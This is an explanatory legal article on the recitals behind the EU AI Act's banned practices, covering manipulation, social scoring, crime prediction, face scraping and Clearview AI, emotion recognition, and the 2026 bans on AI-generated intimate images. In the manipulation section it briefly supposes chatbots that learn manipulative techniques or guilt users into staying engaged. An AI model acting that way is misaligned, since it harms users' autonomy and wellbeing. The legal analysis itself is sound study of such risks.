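# The recitals behind the EU AI Act's banned AI practices

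## What are these recitals, and what legal weight do they carry?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it in 2024. Its rules depend on risk: most AI systems face light duties or none, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements to go on the market, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The bans apply to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

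Like other EU laws, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) opens with a preamble of numbered paragraphs called recitals, where the legislators give their reasons, as the EU treaties require. The articles that follow lay down the rules. The Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles, and the recitals usually use "should" where the articles use "shall". Recitals 28 to 45 relate to Article 5, which sets out the banned practices.

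| Recital | Subject | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | The general case for banning some practices | Article 5 as a whole |
| 29 | Harmful manipulation; exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) |
| 30 | Biometric categorisation: sorting people by data such as facial images, here to infer sensitive traits | Article 5(1)(g) |
| 31 | Social scoring | Article 5(1)(c) |
| 32–41 | Real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, usually live facial recognition | Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to (7) |
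| 42 | Predicting crime solely from profiling (automated evaluation of personal data) or personality traits | Article 5(1)(d) |
| 43 | Untargeted scraping of facial images | Article 5(1)(e) |
| 44 | Emotion recognition at work and in education | Article 5(1)(f) |
| 45 | Prohibitions in other EU law | Article 5(8) |

The order is untidy, probably in part because the list of bans grew. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed four bans in 2021: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. During negotiations, Parliament and the Council added points (d) to (g) and extended the social scoring ban to private companies.

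### What a recital can do

The basic rule comes from *Nilsson* (C-162/97), a 1998 judgment on the artificial insemination of cattle. The EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles. In later judgments, the Court added that a recital cannot support a reading clearly contrary to an article's wording.

Recitals still matter, because articles are often unclear. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), for example, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The EU's general data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing but does not define "decision", so the Court had to determine whether theEU r 'decision' was the score itself or only the lender's refusal. The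 Court thought the article's wording broad enough to include the score, and found confirmation in recital 71, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that the score itself counts as a decision where the lender draws strongly on it. The Court was also concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, so the recital was not its only reason. But the recital helped the Court interpret a word that the article had left undefined, which is about as much as a recital can do.

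*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide, gives the same working rule: recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities read the articles in light of them. A company can reasonably rely on a recital that explains a word in an article, but a recital is a poor defence if it adds an exception that the article lacks.

Like the recitals, the Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 are a non-binding aid to interpreting Article 5. In them, the Commission explains how it reads the article and gives practical examples, but acknowledges that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice. Parliament and the Council adopted the recitals together with the articles, so a recital is evidence of what the legislators meant. The Guidelines are one institution's later opinion, but they still matter in practice because the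 Commission's AI Office enforces part of the Act, and Article 99 requires member states to take Commission guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

### The general reasons, and a test for new bans

Recital 28 states that AI, for all its benefits, offers new and powerful tools for manipulation, exploitation and social control. The legislators call such practices "particularly harmful and abusive" and want to ban them because they contradict the Union's values (human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law) and the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the rights of the child.

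This argument concerns the nature of a practice more than the size of a risk. For high-risk systems, the legislators weighed the severity of a harm against its probability. The banned practices are supposed to be wrong in themselves, although several of the bans include a threshold of harm. Recital 28 is not a general ban, however. A company that does something harmful and abusive does not breach Article 5 unless the practice is listed there, and only new legislation can lengthen the list.

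An AI practice that is not on the Act's list of bans may well be prohibited by other Union law. Article 5(8) leaves those other prohibitions in place, and recital 45 names data protection, non-discrimination, consumer protection and competition law as examples.

Recital 28 has already had one practical use. Article 112(1) obliges the Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing, and the first result is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May and numbered COM(2026) 234. For changes to the list of high-risk uses, the Act contains criteria. For changes to the bans it has none, so the Commission inferred them from the rationale of the law, beginning with recital 28. It settled on at least two conditions, both of which must hold:

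- new or emerging AI practices undermine EU values or Charter rights, and the current list does not cover them;
- gaps remain despite other EU legislation, so that the bans need review.

The first condition is close to recital 28. The Commission relied on Article 5(8) for the second and went some way beyond its text. Article 5(8) preserves other prohibitions, but it does not follow that Article 5 exists mainly to fill the gaps between them. The second condition is still a sensible enough policy for when to legislate.

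It is also demanding. One member state suggested banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware, and the Commission replied that other EU law seemed to cover the risk. Some respondents to a public consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission had no evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient there and saw no immediate need to amend Article 5. It judged that points (a) and (b) already cover the worst cases of "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices against their interests. The Commission left the list unchanged on all three issues and marked them for monitoring.

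Only slightly over a tenth of the 547 responses to the consultation proposed additional bans, and most member states present at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need for any. They had little basis for judging, since the bans had applied for about three months and no enforcement system yet existed. But several respondents had raised AI-generated nude images, and the Commission found the same problem when it searched incident databases. Legislators were already negotiating on that subject, and they acted seven weeks after the Commission's report.

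### The two bans added in 2026

The vehicle was the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending regulation that otherwise mostly delays and simplifies the AI Act's requirements. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, as the law firm Cooley noted. It inserts two points into Article 5(1):

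- Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent.
- Point (bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for police investigations.

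The reasons are in recitals 10 to 16 of the amending regulation. In recital 10 the legislators repeat the formula of recital 28 and point to the widespread use of such systems since 2024. Recital 11 describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, in particular against women, and AI as a way to commit it at scale. The legislators add that even wholly synthetic material depicting children risks normalising abuse. In recital 14 they defend the bans against a possible court challenge, conceding that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business but arguing that they are narrow enough to be proportionate. The last two recitals leave criminal prosecution and national remedies in place and note that states may not punish the same conduct twice.

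The Commission's second condition needs to be addressed because EU directives on child sexual abuse and on violence against women already existed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, responded to this point in the press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, saying that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, is "not nearly enough". The new bans apply to the tool itself.

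Applying the ban to the tool is awkward, because almost any capable image generator could produce this material. The legislators therefore limited providers' responsibility, putting some of the limits in the article and others only in recital 12.

| Issue | Article 5, as amended | Only in recital 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Systems intended for this output; and systems where it is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, if adequate safeguards are missing | Providers may go on developing the underlying technical capability |
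| Standard for safeguards | "Reasonable and adequate", so as to "reliably prevent" the output | Adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood |
| After misuse | Safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse | Corrections need only be reasonable for the system, given how the provider released it (open source, for instance) |
| Key terms | "Realistic" and "intimate parts", without definitions | A list of body parts; cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside |
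| Consent | Explicit consent of the person depicted | An exception for medical care of patients who cannot consent |
| Edits to existing intimate material | No ban if the edit neither increases exposure nor alters the sexual activity | Examples, such as a new background or better contrast |

Much of the right-hand column is ordinary explanation, and a court could use it roughly as the Court of Justice used recital 71 in *SCHUFA*. The freedom to develop a capability already follows from the article, which bans only marketing, putting into service and use. The list of body parts gives meaning to an undefined term.

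The standard for safeguards is harder to settle. The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is less demanding than the article's "reliably prevent", so a provider whose filter stops most attempts would prefer to be judged by the recital. A court might accept the recital's wording as an interpretation of "reasonable and adequate", since no filter is perfect. It should be less willing to do so when a filter repeatedly fails on simple requests, because the recital would then be replacing the article's word "reliably". Recital 12 lists measures for providers to consider, including data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline such requests), content filters and abuse detection.

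The medical exception looks weakest. Point (ba) requires explicit consent and has no exception for an unconscious patient. Recital 12 has one, for diagnosis and treatment by medical professionals, but under *Nilsson* a recital cannot create an exception to an article. A court that wanted to protect a hospital would therefore need other grounds, perhaps in the Charter. It is hard to imagine anyone prosecuting an emergency ward, but the drafting is poor. Recital 13 has a similar problem. It lists safety testing among the activities covered by a "without right" defence, but the article refers to defences under national law. If a member state has no such defence for testers, the recital does not obviously give them one.

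Article 5's ban on using these systems, as opposed to selling them, applies only to a deployer who uses the system for the purpose of generating the material, so it does not cover accidental output. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who "undresses" a classmate with an app at home therefore seems to fall outside Article 5, though quite possibly not outside the criminal law. The ban on use is thus narrower than some of the coverage suggests; *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose.

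The obvious criticism of the ban is that it was rushed, and Stanciuc described the rules as "fast-tracked". The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban, which became law less than eight months later. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57. In recital 11, the legislators argued that the spread of nudification apps had created "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". Urgency is a fair reason for moving quickly, but a less convincing one for leaving the meaning of "intimate parts" and the medical exception in a recital, when a few more lines in the article would have made them binding.

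On 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines on them to complement the 2025 Guidelines. It is taking comments until 8 January 2027, but providers must comply with the bans in the meantime. The final guidelines will be no more binding than recital 12, and they cannot resolve a conflict between that recital and the article.

### Dates and fines

The eight original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's provisions on penalties followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission dates the rules for enforcing the bans from 2 August 2026. The bans therefore bound companies and public bodies for eighteen months before the enforcement rules took effect. Points (ba) and (bb) have applied since 2 December 2026 and could be enforced from that day.

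National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Under the amending regulation, the AI Office generally handles AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. People can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court.

The maximum fine for breaching any of the bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two. The amending regulation extended the lower ceiling to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps", but only for lesser infringements (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small mid-cap that markets a nudification app therefore still faces the higher ceiling.

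## Why does the Act ban manipulation, social scoring and predicting crime from profiles?

The bans in points (a) to (d) of Article 5(1) all depend on qualifying words, such as "significant" harm, "unrelated" contexts and "solely". Recitals 29, 31 and 42 matter most where they deal with those words.

### Manipulation and exploitation

In recital 29, the European Union's legislators object to AI that steers people in ways that damage "their autonomy, decision-making and free choices". They do not object to persuasion itself, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe as giving people accurate information openly and leaving them free to judge it. Manipulation, according to the guidelines, usually works covertly and exploits biases or weaknesses.

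Point (a), on manipulation, has four conditions:

- someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided;
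- the result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Recital 29 also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist, or that deceive them anyway. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot therefore lowers the risk of deception but is not a complete defence. The Commission gives one example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

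Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may already be less able to make one. The Commission's example for children is a toy that rewards them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. *Prohibited practices*, a short list of examples from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes a similar toy. The recital lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The Commission would add migrants and people deep in debt, but not people who are merely lonely, because anyone can be lonely.

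Neither point (a) nor point (b) defines significant harm, but the recital describes it as "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests" and includes harms that build up over time. Including cumulative harm is important for addictive products, which rarely injure anyone in a single session, and it fits easily within the article's wording. The recital also refers to harm to groups, which the wording of point (b) supports less clearly. The legislators mentioned groups in the harm condition of point (a) but not in point (b), and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. The Commission would read the two points the same way. The difference may be small in practice, since harm to a group normally includes harm to some person in it.

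Recital 29 also contains exclusions that the article lacks. It protects medical practices, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, when they follow the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. This exclusion is safer than the medical exception for intimate images in recital 12 of the 2026 amending regulation, because the article's conditions lead to much the same result. A patient who has agreed to a treatment has made an informed decision, and successful treatment is not a significant harm.

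Common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, including in advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation, but an advertiser can still break the rules in a particular case. For example, the Commission describes a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy as manipulation, although the ban would still require significant harm.

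The legislators' remark about external factors is oddly drafted. They say that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from factors outside the system, which the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or control. But the article also covers effects, so lacking intention would not be enough to escape it. In the Guidelines, the Commission reinterprets the remark as a point about causation. If an unforeseeable event in someone's private life explains the harm, the AI system did not cause it. That reading is sensible, and the article supports it by requiring a causal link.

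### Must anyone intend the manipulation?

Under recital 29, the provider or deployer does not have to intend the harm. The article does not require them to intend to distort behaviour either, because having that effect is enough. It is less clear whether they must intend the technique to be manipulative, because the article says "purposefully manipulative".

A provider could argue that the word "purposefully" in the article requires that a person meant to manipulate. The argument has some force, because the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, given the size of the fines. The recital omits "purposefully" and refers only to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", but under *Nilsson* a court cannot use a recital to delete a word from an article.

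The Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. This includes techniques that a system learned from its training data, or because the people who trained it rated manipulative outputs more highly, even if nobody wanted that result. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any likely significant harm. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which "purposefully" does not apply. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts is not necessarily deceptive, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

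Both readings have problems. If a person must intend the manipulation, the words "or the effect" add almost nothing for manipulative techniques, since someone who deliberately manipulates people already has the objective of changing their behaviour. The Commission's reading, however, stretches "purposefully" to cover systems that nobody meant to be manipulative. A court might reasonably choose a reading in between. If a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, learns from its tests that the chatbot does so by making them feel guilty about leaving, and releases it anyway, the manipulation is fairly easy to describe as purposeful, unlike a quirk that no reasonable test would have found.

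### Therapy chatbots

Self-help therapy chatbots, which offer emotional support in conversation, are hard to classify under the AI Act. A member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, and the European Commission considered the question in its 2026 review and decided to monitor them. Some qualify as medical devices and must meet the strict rules for those. The most harmful may fall under the bans in points (a) and (b). Most of the others fit no high-risk category, unless they recognise emotions, so the Act's main requirement is that users be told they are talking to a machine.

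The examples in the Guidelines are easier to decide than most real cases. A well-being chatbot that pushes users into extreme exercise without rest or water, putting them at risk of heart attacks, breaches point (a) even if its provider never intended this. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking does not breach it, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

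A provider might instead train a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it. Over several months, a user with depression comes to depend on it, withdraws from friends and gives up treatment. Under Recital 29, harm that accumulates over time still counts, which helps the user's case, though the Commission concedes that psychological harm is hard to measure. The provider would argue that the depression came first and was an external factor. That defence should be weaker here than for an ordinary app if the provider offers the chatbot to people in distress, because it can then foresee having users like this one.

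Point (b) might be easier to rely on if the user has a long-term mental impairment that counts as a disability. A user who is simply lonely would have to rely on point (a), which includes the disputed word "purposefully". The exclusion for medical treatment is unlikely to help the provider much. If it has marketed the chatbot as a well-being tool to avoid the rules on medical devices, it would struggle to claim later that it was treating patients in line with medical standards.

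*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles on the bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5 by early 2026.

### Social scoring

In recital 31, the European Union's legislators say that social scoring by "public or private actors" may lead to discrimination, exclude certain groups, and violate dignity, equality and justice. The article mentions neither kind of actor, so its wording already covers both, and the recital confirms this. The Brussels researcher Genicot points out that social scoring caused little debate between Parliament and the Council compared with live biometric identification.

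Under point (c), an AI system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time. It must do so on the basis of their social behaviour or of personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The resulting score must then lead to at least one of the following:

- detrimental or unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated;
- detrimental or unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

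The word "unfavourable" widens the ban because treatment can be unfavourable without causing damage. The Commission says in its Guidelines that singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection can be enough. The recital omits "unfavourable" from the second trigger, but the article's wording prevails.

A more important difference is that the recital describes scores based on data about people's social behaviour "in multiple contexts", a phrase that does not appear in the article. Scoring people on only one kind of behaviour should not put a company outside the ban. The first trigger requires a mismatch between where the data came from and where the score has its effect, which can occur with data from a single source. The second trigger does not depend on contexts at all. In the recital, the phrase applies to social behaviour but not to personal characteristics, and it makes most sense as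 a description of the typical case. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban in much the same way, as applying "particularly" where the information comes from multiple unrelated contexts.

The Commission illustrates the test with a life insurer that obtains information about applicants' spending from a bank. An AI system analyses the information and recommends refusing some applicants or charging them more. The spending records cover a period of time and reveal behaviour, and a higher premium is unfavourable treatment. Because the data comes from banking and the treatment occurs in life insurance, the first trigger applies and the practice is banned. This holds even if an employee makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important part in it.

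The example is a little too easy, however, because the Commission simply states that the spending data is unrelated to eligibility for life insurance. A real insurer would argue that spending on alcohol or gym membership helps to predict how long someone will live. The better reply is that the article's test is whether the contexts are related, and a statistical correlation does not make them so. Otherwise, almost any data that improved a prediction would count as related, and the first trigger would apply only to scores that did not work. In an inspection, the Commission expects the provider and deployer to show that they used only data related to the context.

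Ordinary credit scoring differs from social scoring because a lender that looks at an applicant's income, expenses and debts is using financial data for a financial decision. EU consumer credit law also specifies what lenders may consider, and bars them from using information from social networks or special categories of personal data, such as health data. The Commission's other examples follow the same approach.

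| Data | Consequence | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Spending data from a bank | Refusal of life insurance, or a higher premium | Banned |
| Income, expenses and debts | A decision on a loan | Allowed, if it complies with consumer credit law |
| Unrelated personal characteristics | A decision on a housing loan | Banned |
| Speeding recorded by a device in the car | A higher premium from the insurer offering that tariff | Allowed, if the increase is proportionate |
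| A spouse's nationality, or behaviour on social platforms | A fraud check on someone receiving benefits | Banned |
| Late library books and too little volunteering | Loss of public benefits | Banned |

The Commission's refugee camp example is less persuasive. The Commission would allow authorities to use data on how people behaved in the camps for decisions about resettlement or employment, because the data is "relevant". But conduct in a camp and suitability for a job look like different contexts, and they seem no more closely related than spending and life insurance.

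The last sentence of recital 31 protects "lawful evaluation practices" that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. The article contains no such exception. Taken literally, the sentence would allow a member state to exempt a scoring scheme from the ban by passing a law to authorise it. The Commission avoids that result by insisting that the national law comply with EU law, that the data come from a related context and that the treatment be proportionate. A practice therefore qualifies as lawful evaluation only if it would have passed the article's test anyway, so the sentence does little more than confirm that scoring is often legitimate.

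A score that the ban doesn't cover may still fall under other rules. Credit scoring and AI for pricing life and health insurance are high-risk under the AI Act, but the 2026 amending regulation postpones the high-risk rules so that technical standards can be ready first (Mayer Brown, 2026). Since the *SCHUFA* judgment, credit scoring is also more likely to fall under the data protection rules on automated decisions. In *Unfit for purpose*, Arnal (2025) criticises this overlap between the AI Act and data protection rules as sometimes contradictory.

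### Predicting crime

Recital 42 bases its argument on the presumption of innocence, under which people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". The EU directive on that presumption applies only once someone is a suspect or has been accused. The legislators apply the idea earlier, when there may be no crime and no suspect. This is reasonable, since a system might flag someone because people with similar debts and cars have offended more often. Unlike an accused person, they would have no evidence of their own wrongdoing to answer.

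Point (d) bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "solely" from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics. The article gives no examples of these traits, but the recital lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Special arrangements for Ireland and Denmark limit how far the ban binds their police.

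The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. A police officer who approves a score based only on someone's nationality and debts does not meet this condition. The recital could mislead readers on this point, because the legislators object there to judging people "without a reasonable suspicion" and "without human assessment", which might suggest that an officer can make any system lawful by reviewing its scores.

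How much besides a profile is needed before a prediction no longer rests "solely" on one? In the Guidelines, the Commission says that the extra elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police forces cannot add a token fact to avoid the ban. It regards the following as banned, or likely to be:

- a system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status;
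- a tax authority's tool that looks for possible criminals using dual nationality, place of birth and number of children;
- a police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

The Commission would, however, let a judge use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, even if the tool considers income and employment, which are similar to the "level of debt" in the recital. It reasons that the defendant already faces a serious charge and that the judge is assessing grounds for detention. But a low income can still raise the score, so a poorer defendant may look riskier than a richer one with the same record. The Act permits this because it bans only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits.

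Under recital 42, the ban also does not cover tools that do not profile individuals, such as software that looks for financial fraud by companies in suspicious transactions, or customs tools that predict where drugs or illicit goods are, for instance from known trafficking routes. These examples clarify the ban more than they narrow it, since the article applies only to risk assessments of natural persons. It is less clear whether the ban covers profiling a sole trader's business, because that may amount to profiling the owner.

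It is also unclear how far the ban covers private companies. The article does not mention the police, and the Commission accepts that the ban can apply to a company acting for them, or to a bank that has to screen customers for money laundering. The Commission would exclude businesses that profile customers to protect their own interests, where any prediction of crime is "purely accidental and secondary". That exclusion appears in neither the article nor the recital, and it does not obviously cover a shop whose system is designed to predict who will steal.

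Campaigners wanted a broader ban. During negotiations on the Act, 38 civil society organisations argued in an open letter that predictive policing disproportionately targets the most marginalised people and undermines the presumption of innocence, as Computer Weekly reported in *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, had called for a ban in 2021. In *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, it objected that the final deal left out systems that target areas, and that further caveats could weaken what remained. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the Act does not entirely prohibit crime prediction.

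The ban omits place-based systems because the legislators justified it by the presumption of innocence. A map of likely burglaries does not identify anyone as a suspect, so it does not violate the principle that people should answer only for what they do. Such a map may still be unfair, because police record more crime where they patrol more, and a system trained on those records can send them back to the same districts, where the residents may be mostly poor or from a minority. An argument based on discrimination would have covered these systems more easily. However, the Commission treats a system as person-based if it uses a neighbourhood's risk score to profile someone who lives there, and the ban then applies if the prediction rests solely on that profile.

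Defenders of the narrower ban can reply that tools outside it are still regulated. Police systems that assess a person's risk of offending, but not solely from a profile, are on the high-risk list and require trained human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from high-risk status, but not those that profile people, as the European Commission notes in its guidance on a tool for assessing victims of domestic violence. This reply works better for individual scores than for crime maps, because the relevant entry on the list concerns the risk that a natural person will offend, and a pure crime map does not obviously fit it.

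The postponement that Mayer Brown describes weakens the reply further for now, so other laws matter more. The Law Enforcement Directive, which contains the EU's data protection rules for police and criminal justice authorities, prohibits profiling that results in discrimination. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 judgment on the automated screening of air passengers, the Court of Justice required a person to review each match individually, using objective criteria. National police law and criminal procedure may add limits, but these will differ between member states.

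## Why does it ban face scraping, emotion recognition at work and school, and inferring sensitive traits?

In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar García Majado attributes the bans in Article 5(1)(e), (f) and (g) to the European Parliament; the Council proposed no new bans. The three bans concern what software can extract from people's faces, voices and movements.

### Scraping faces

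Article 5(1)(e) bans AI that builds or expands facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Recital 43 is a single sentence that mostly repeats this ban. It adds only the reason, which is that scraping "adds to the feeling of mass surveillance" and may seriously violate people's rights, including their right to privacy.

The "feeling of mass surveillance" harms even people whom nobody ever searches for. Someone who knows that any photo of them could lead a stranger to their name may think twice about attending a protest. That harm begins when a company collects the images, and a good reason for searching them later does not undo it. This is probably why point (e) has no exception, even for the police, although the legislators do not say so. An exception would also have permitted little, since according to the European Commission's Guidelines,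 no legal basis in EU data protection law could justify such scraping.

The ban has no exceptions, but it covers only "untargeted" scraping, a term that neither the recital nor the article defines. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can without focusing on a particular person or group. Searching the web for one suspect, or for victims whom traffickers advertise on social media, is targeted and falls outside the ban. So does a reverse image search that starts from a single photo. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everyone, or by respecting websites' requests not to be crawled.

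The ban also leaves out voice recordings, scraping without AI, and collections of faces that nobody uses for recognition, such as those for training image generators. Leaving out voices is hard to reconcile with recital 43, since a database of voices could also be used to identify people. But the legislators wrote "facial images" in both the ban and the recital, so the recital gives a court no basis for extending the ban to voices.

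### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, is the obvious example of face scraping, and the Commission describes a very similar business without naming Clearview. Clearview's software collects pictures of faces from social media and other websites and converts each face into numbers describing its geometry. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a photo and receives matching pictures with links to where they appeared. The privacy organisation noyb reports that Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

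European data protection authorities acted against Clearview AI before the AI Act banned face scraping. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists most of their decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the Dutch decision.

| Country | Decision |
|---|---|
| France | Order to stop and delete data (December 2021); €20 million fine (October 2022); further €5.2 million for disobeying the order (May 2023) |
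| Italy | €20 million fine (February 2022) |
| United Kingdom | £7.55 million fine and an order to stop and delete data (May 2022) |
| Greece | €20 million fine and an order to stop and delete data (July 2022) |
| Austria | Finding of illegality, without a fine (May 2023) |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and four orders backed by penalties (May 2024) |

Clearview's fines in the EU total €95.7 million, and The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, the company has not paid them. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). The company did not object to that decision in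 time, so it cannot appeal. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison if prosecutors pursue the case and win.

Clearview appealed only in the United Kingdom, where a tribunal quashed its fine in 2023. A higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in October 2025, holding that serving foreign police and government agencies does not put the company beyond UK data protection law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and has yet to give judgment. The issues are whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The AI Act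 does not bind the UK, but the judges are interpreting rules that the UK copied from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so their ruling may interest courts in the EU.

Point (e) adds higher fines than the GDPR's, but these will not deter a company that ignores the lower ones. It may also cover fewer foreign companies than the GDPR, which applies to those that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Under recitals 21 and 22, the AI Act applies to a foreign provider that markets its system in the EU or intends the output for use there, and Clearview could argue that it does neither.

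The ban's effect on customers is uncertain too. Point (e) concerns systems that build or expand a database, and a police officer who only searches one arguably does neither. The Commission leaves identification itself to other rules. It also leaves databases built before the ban to data protection law, as long as nobody expands them by further scraping. In practice, the ban's main effect may be to stop European companies from building face databases like Clearview's.

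### Emotion recognition: two arguments

Point (f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace and in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In recital 44, EU legislators give two arguments for this that would support different bans.

The first is scientific. The legislators have "serious concerns" about the basis of these systems and name three shortcomings:

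- limited reliability: people who feel the same emotion do not consistently show it in the same way;
- lack of specificity: the same expression can accompany different emotions, or none;
- limited generalisability: what holds for one culture or situation may not hold for another.

These terms closely follow *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues that the Commission mentions in its Guidelines. The reviewers examined more than 1,000 studies, concentrating on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people make the expected face more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl, on average, less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not. The review is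 about faces, so it does not directly test systems that combine several signals, such as voice and heart rate.

The second argument is the "imbalance of power" at work and in education. An employee or pupil cannot easily refuse to be watched, and an employer or school can act on the system's output. The legislators fear that this will lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

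Only the second argument, about the imbalance of power, explains why the ban covers work and education. A system that misreads faces in an office will also misread them in a shop or at a border, yet the Act classes emotion recognition in those places as high-risk instead of banning it. García Majado makes this criticism and adds that the imbalance of power is even greater in migration and policing, which Parliament tried to include in the ban. The second argument therefore doesn't explain why the ban covers only work and education.

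The second argument should also last longer. If systems become more accurate, the scientific objection will weaken, but an employer who could read the staff's emotions correctly would have more power over them.

### Does the ban cover emotions inferred from text?

Recital 44 warns about systems that infer people's emotions "on the basis of their biometric data". Point (f) does not contain that phrase, so, read literally, it would stop an employer from using AI to scan staff emails for signs of frustration.

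The Commission reads the article's ban on inferring emotions as limited to biometric data, though the article doesn't state that limit. The Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, and the Commission wants the ban to match the high-risk and transparency rules for such systems. The ban therefore covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not from the words of an email. Under the Act, unlike the GDPR, data can be biometric even if it can't be used to identify the person, so heartbeats and brain signals can count.

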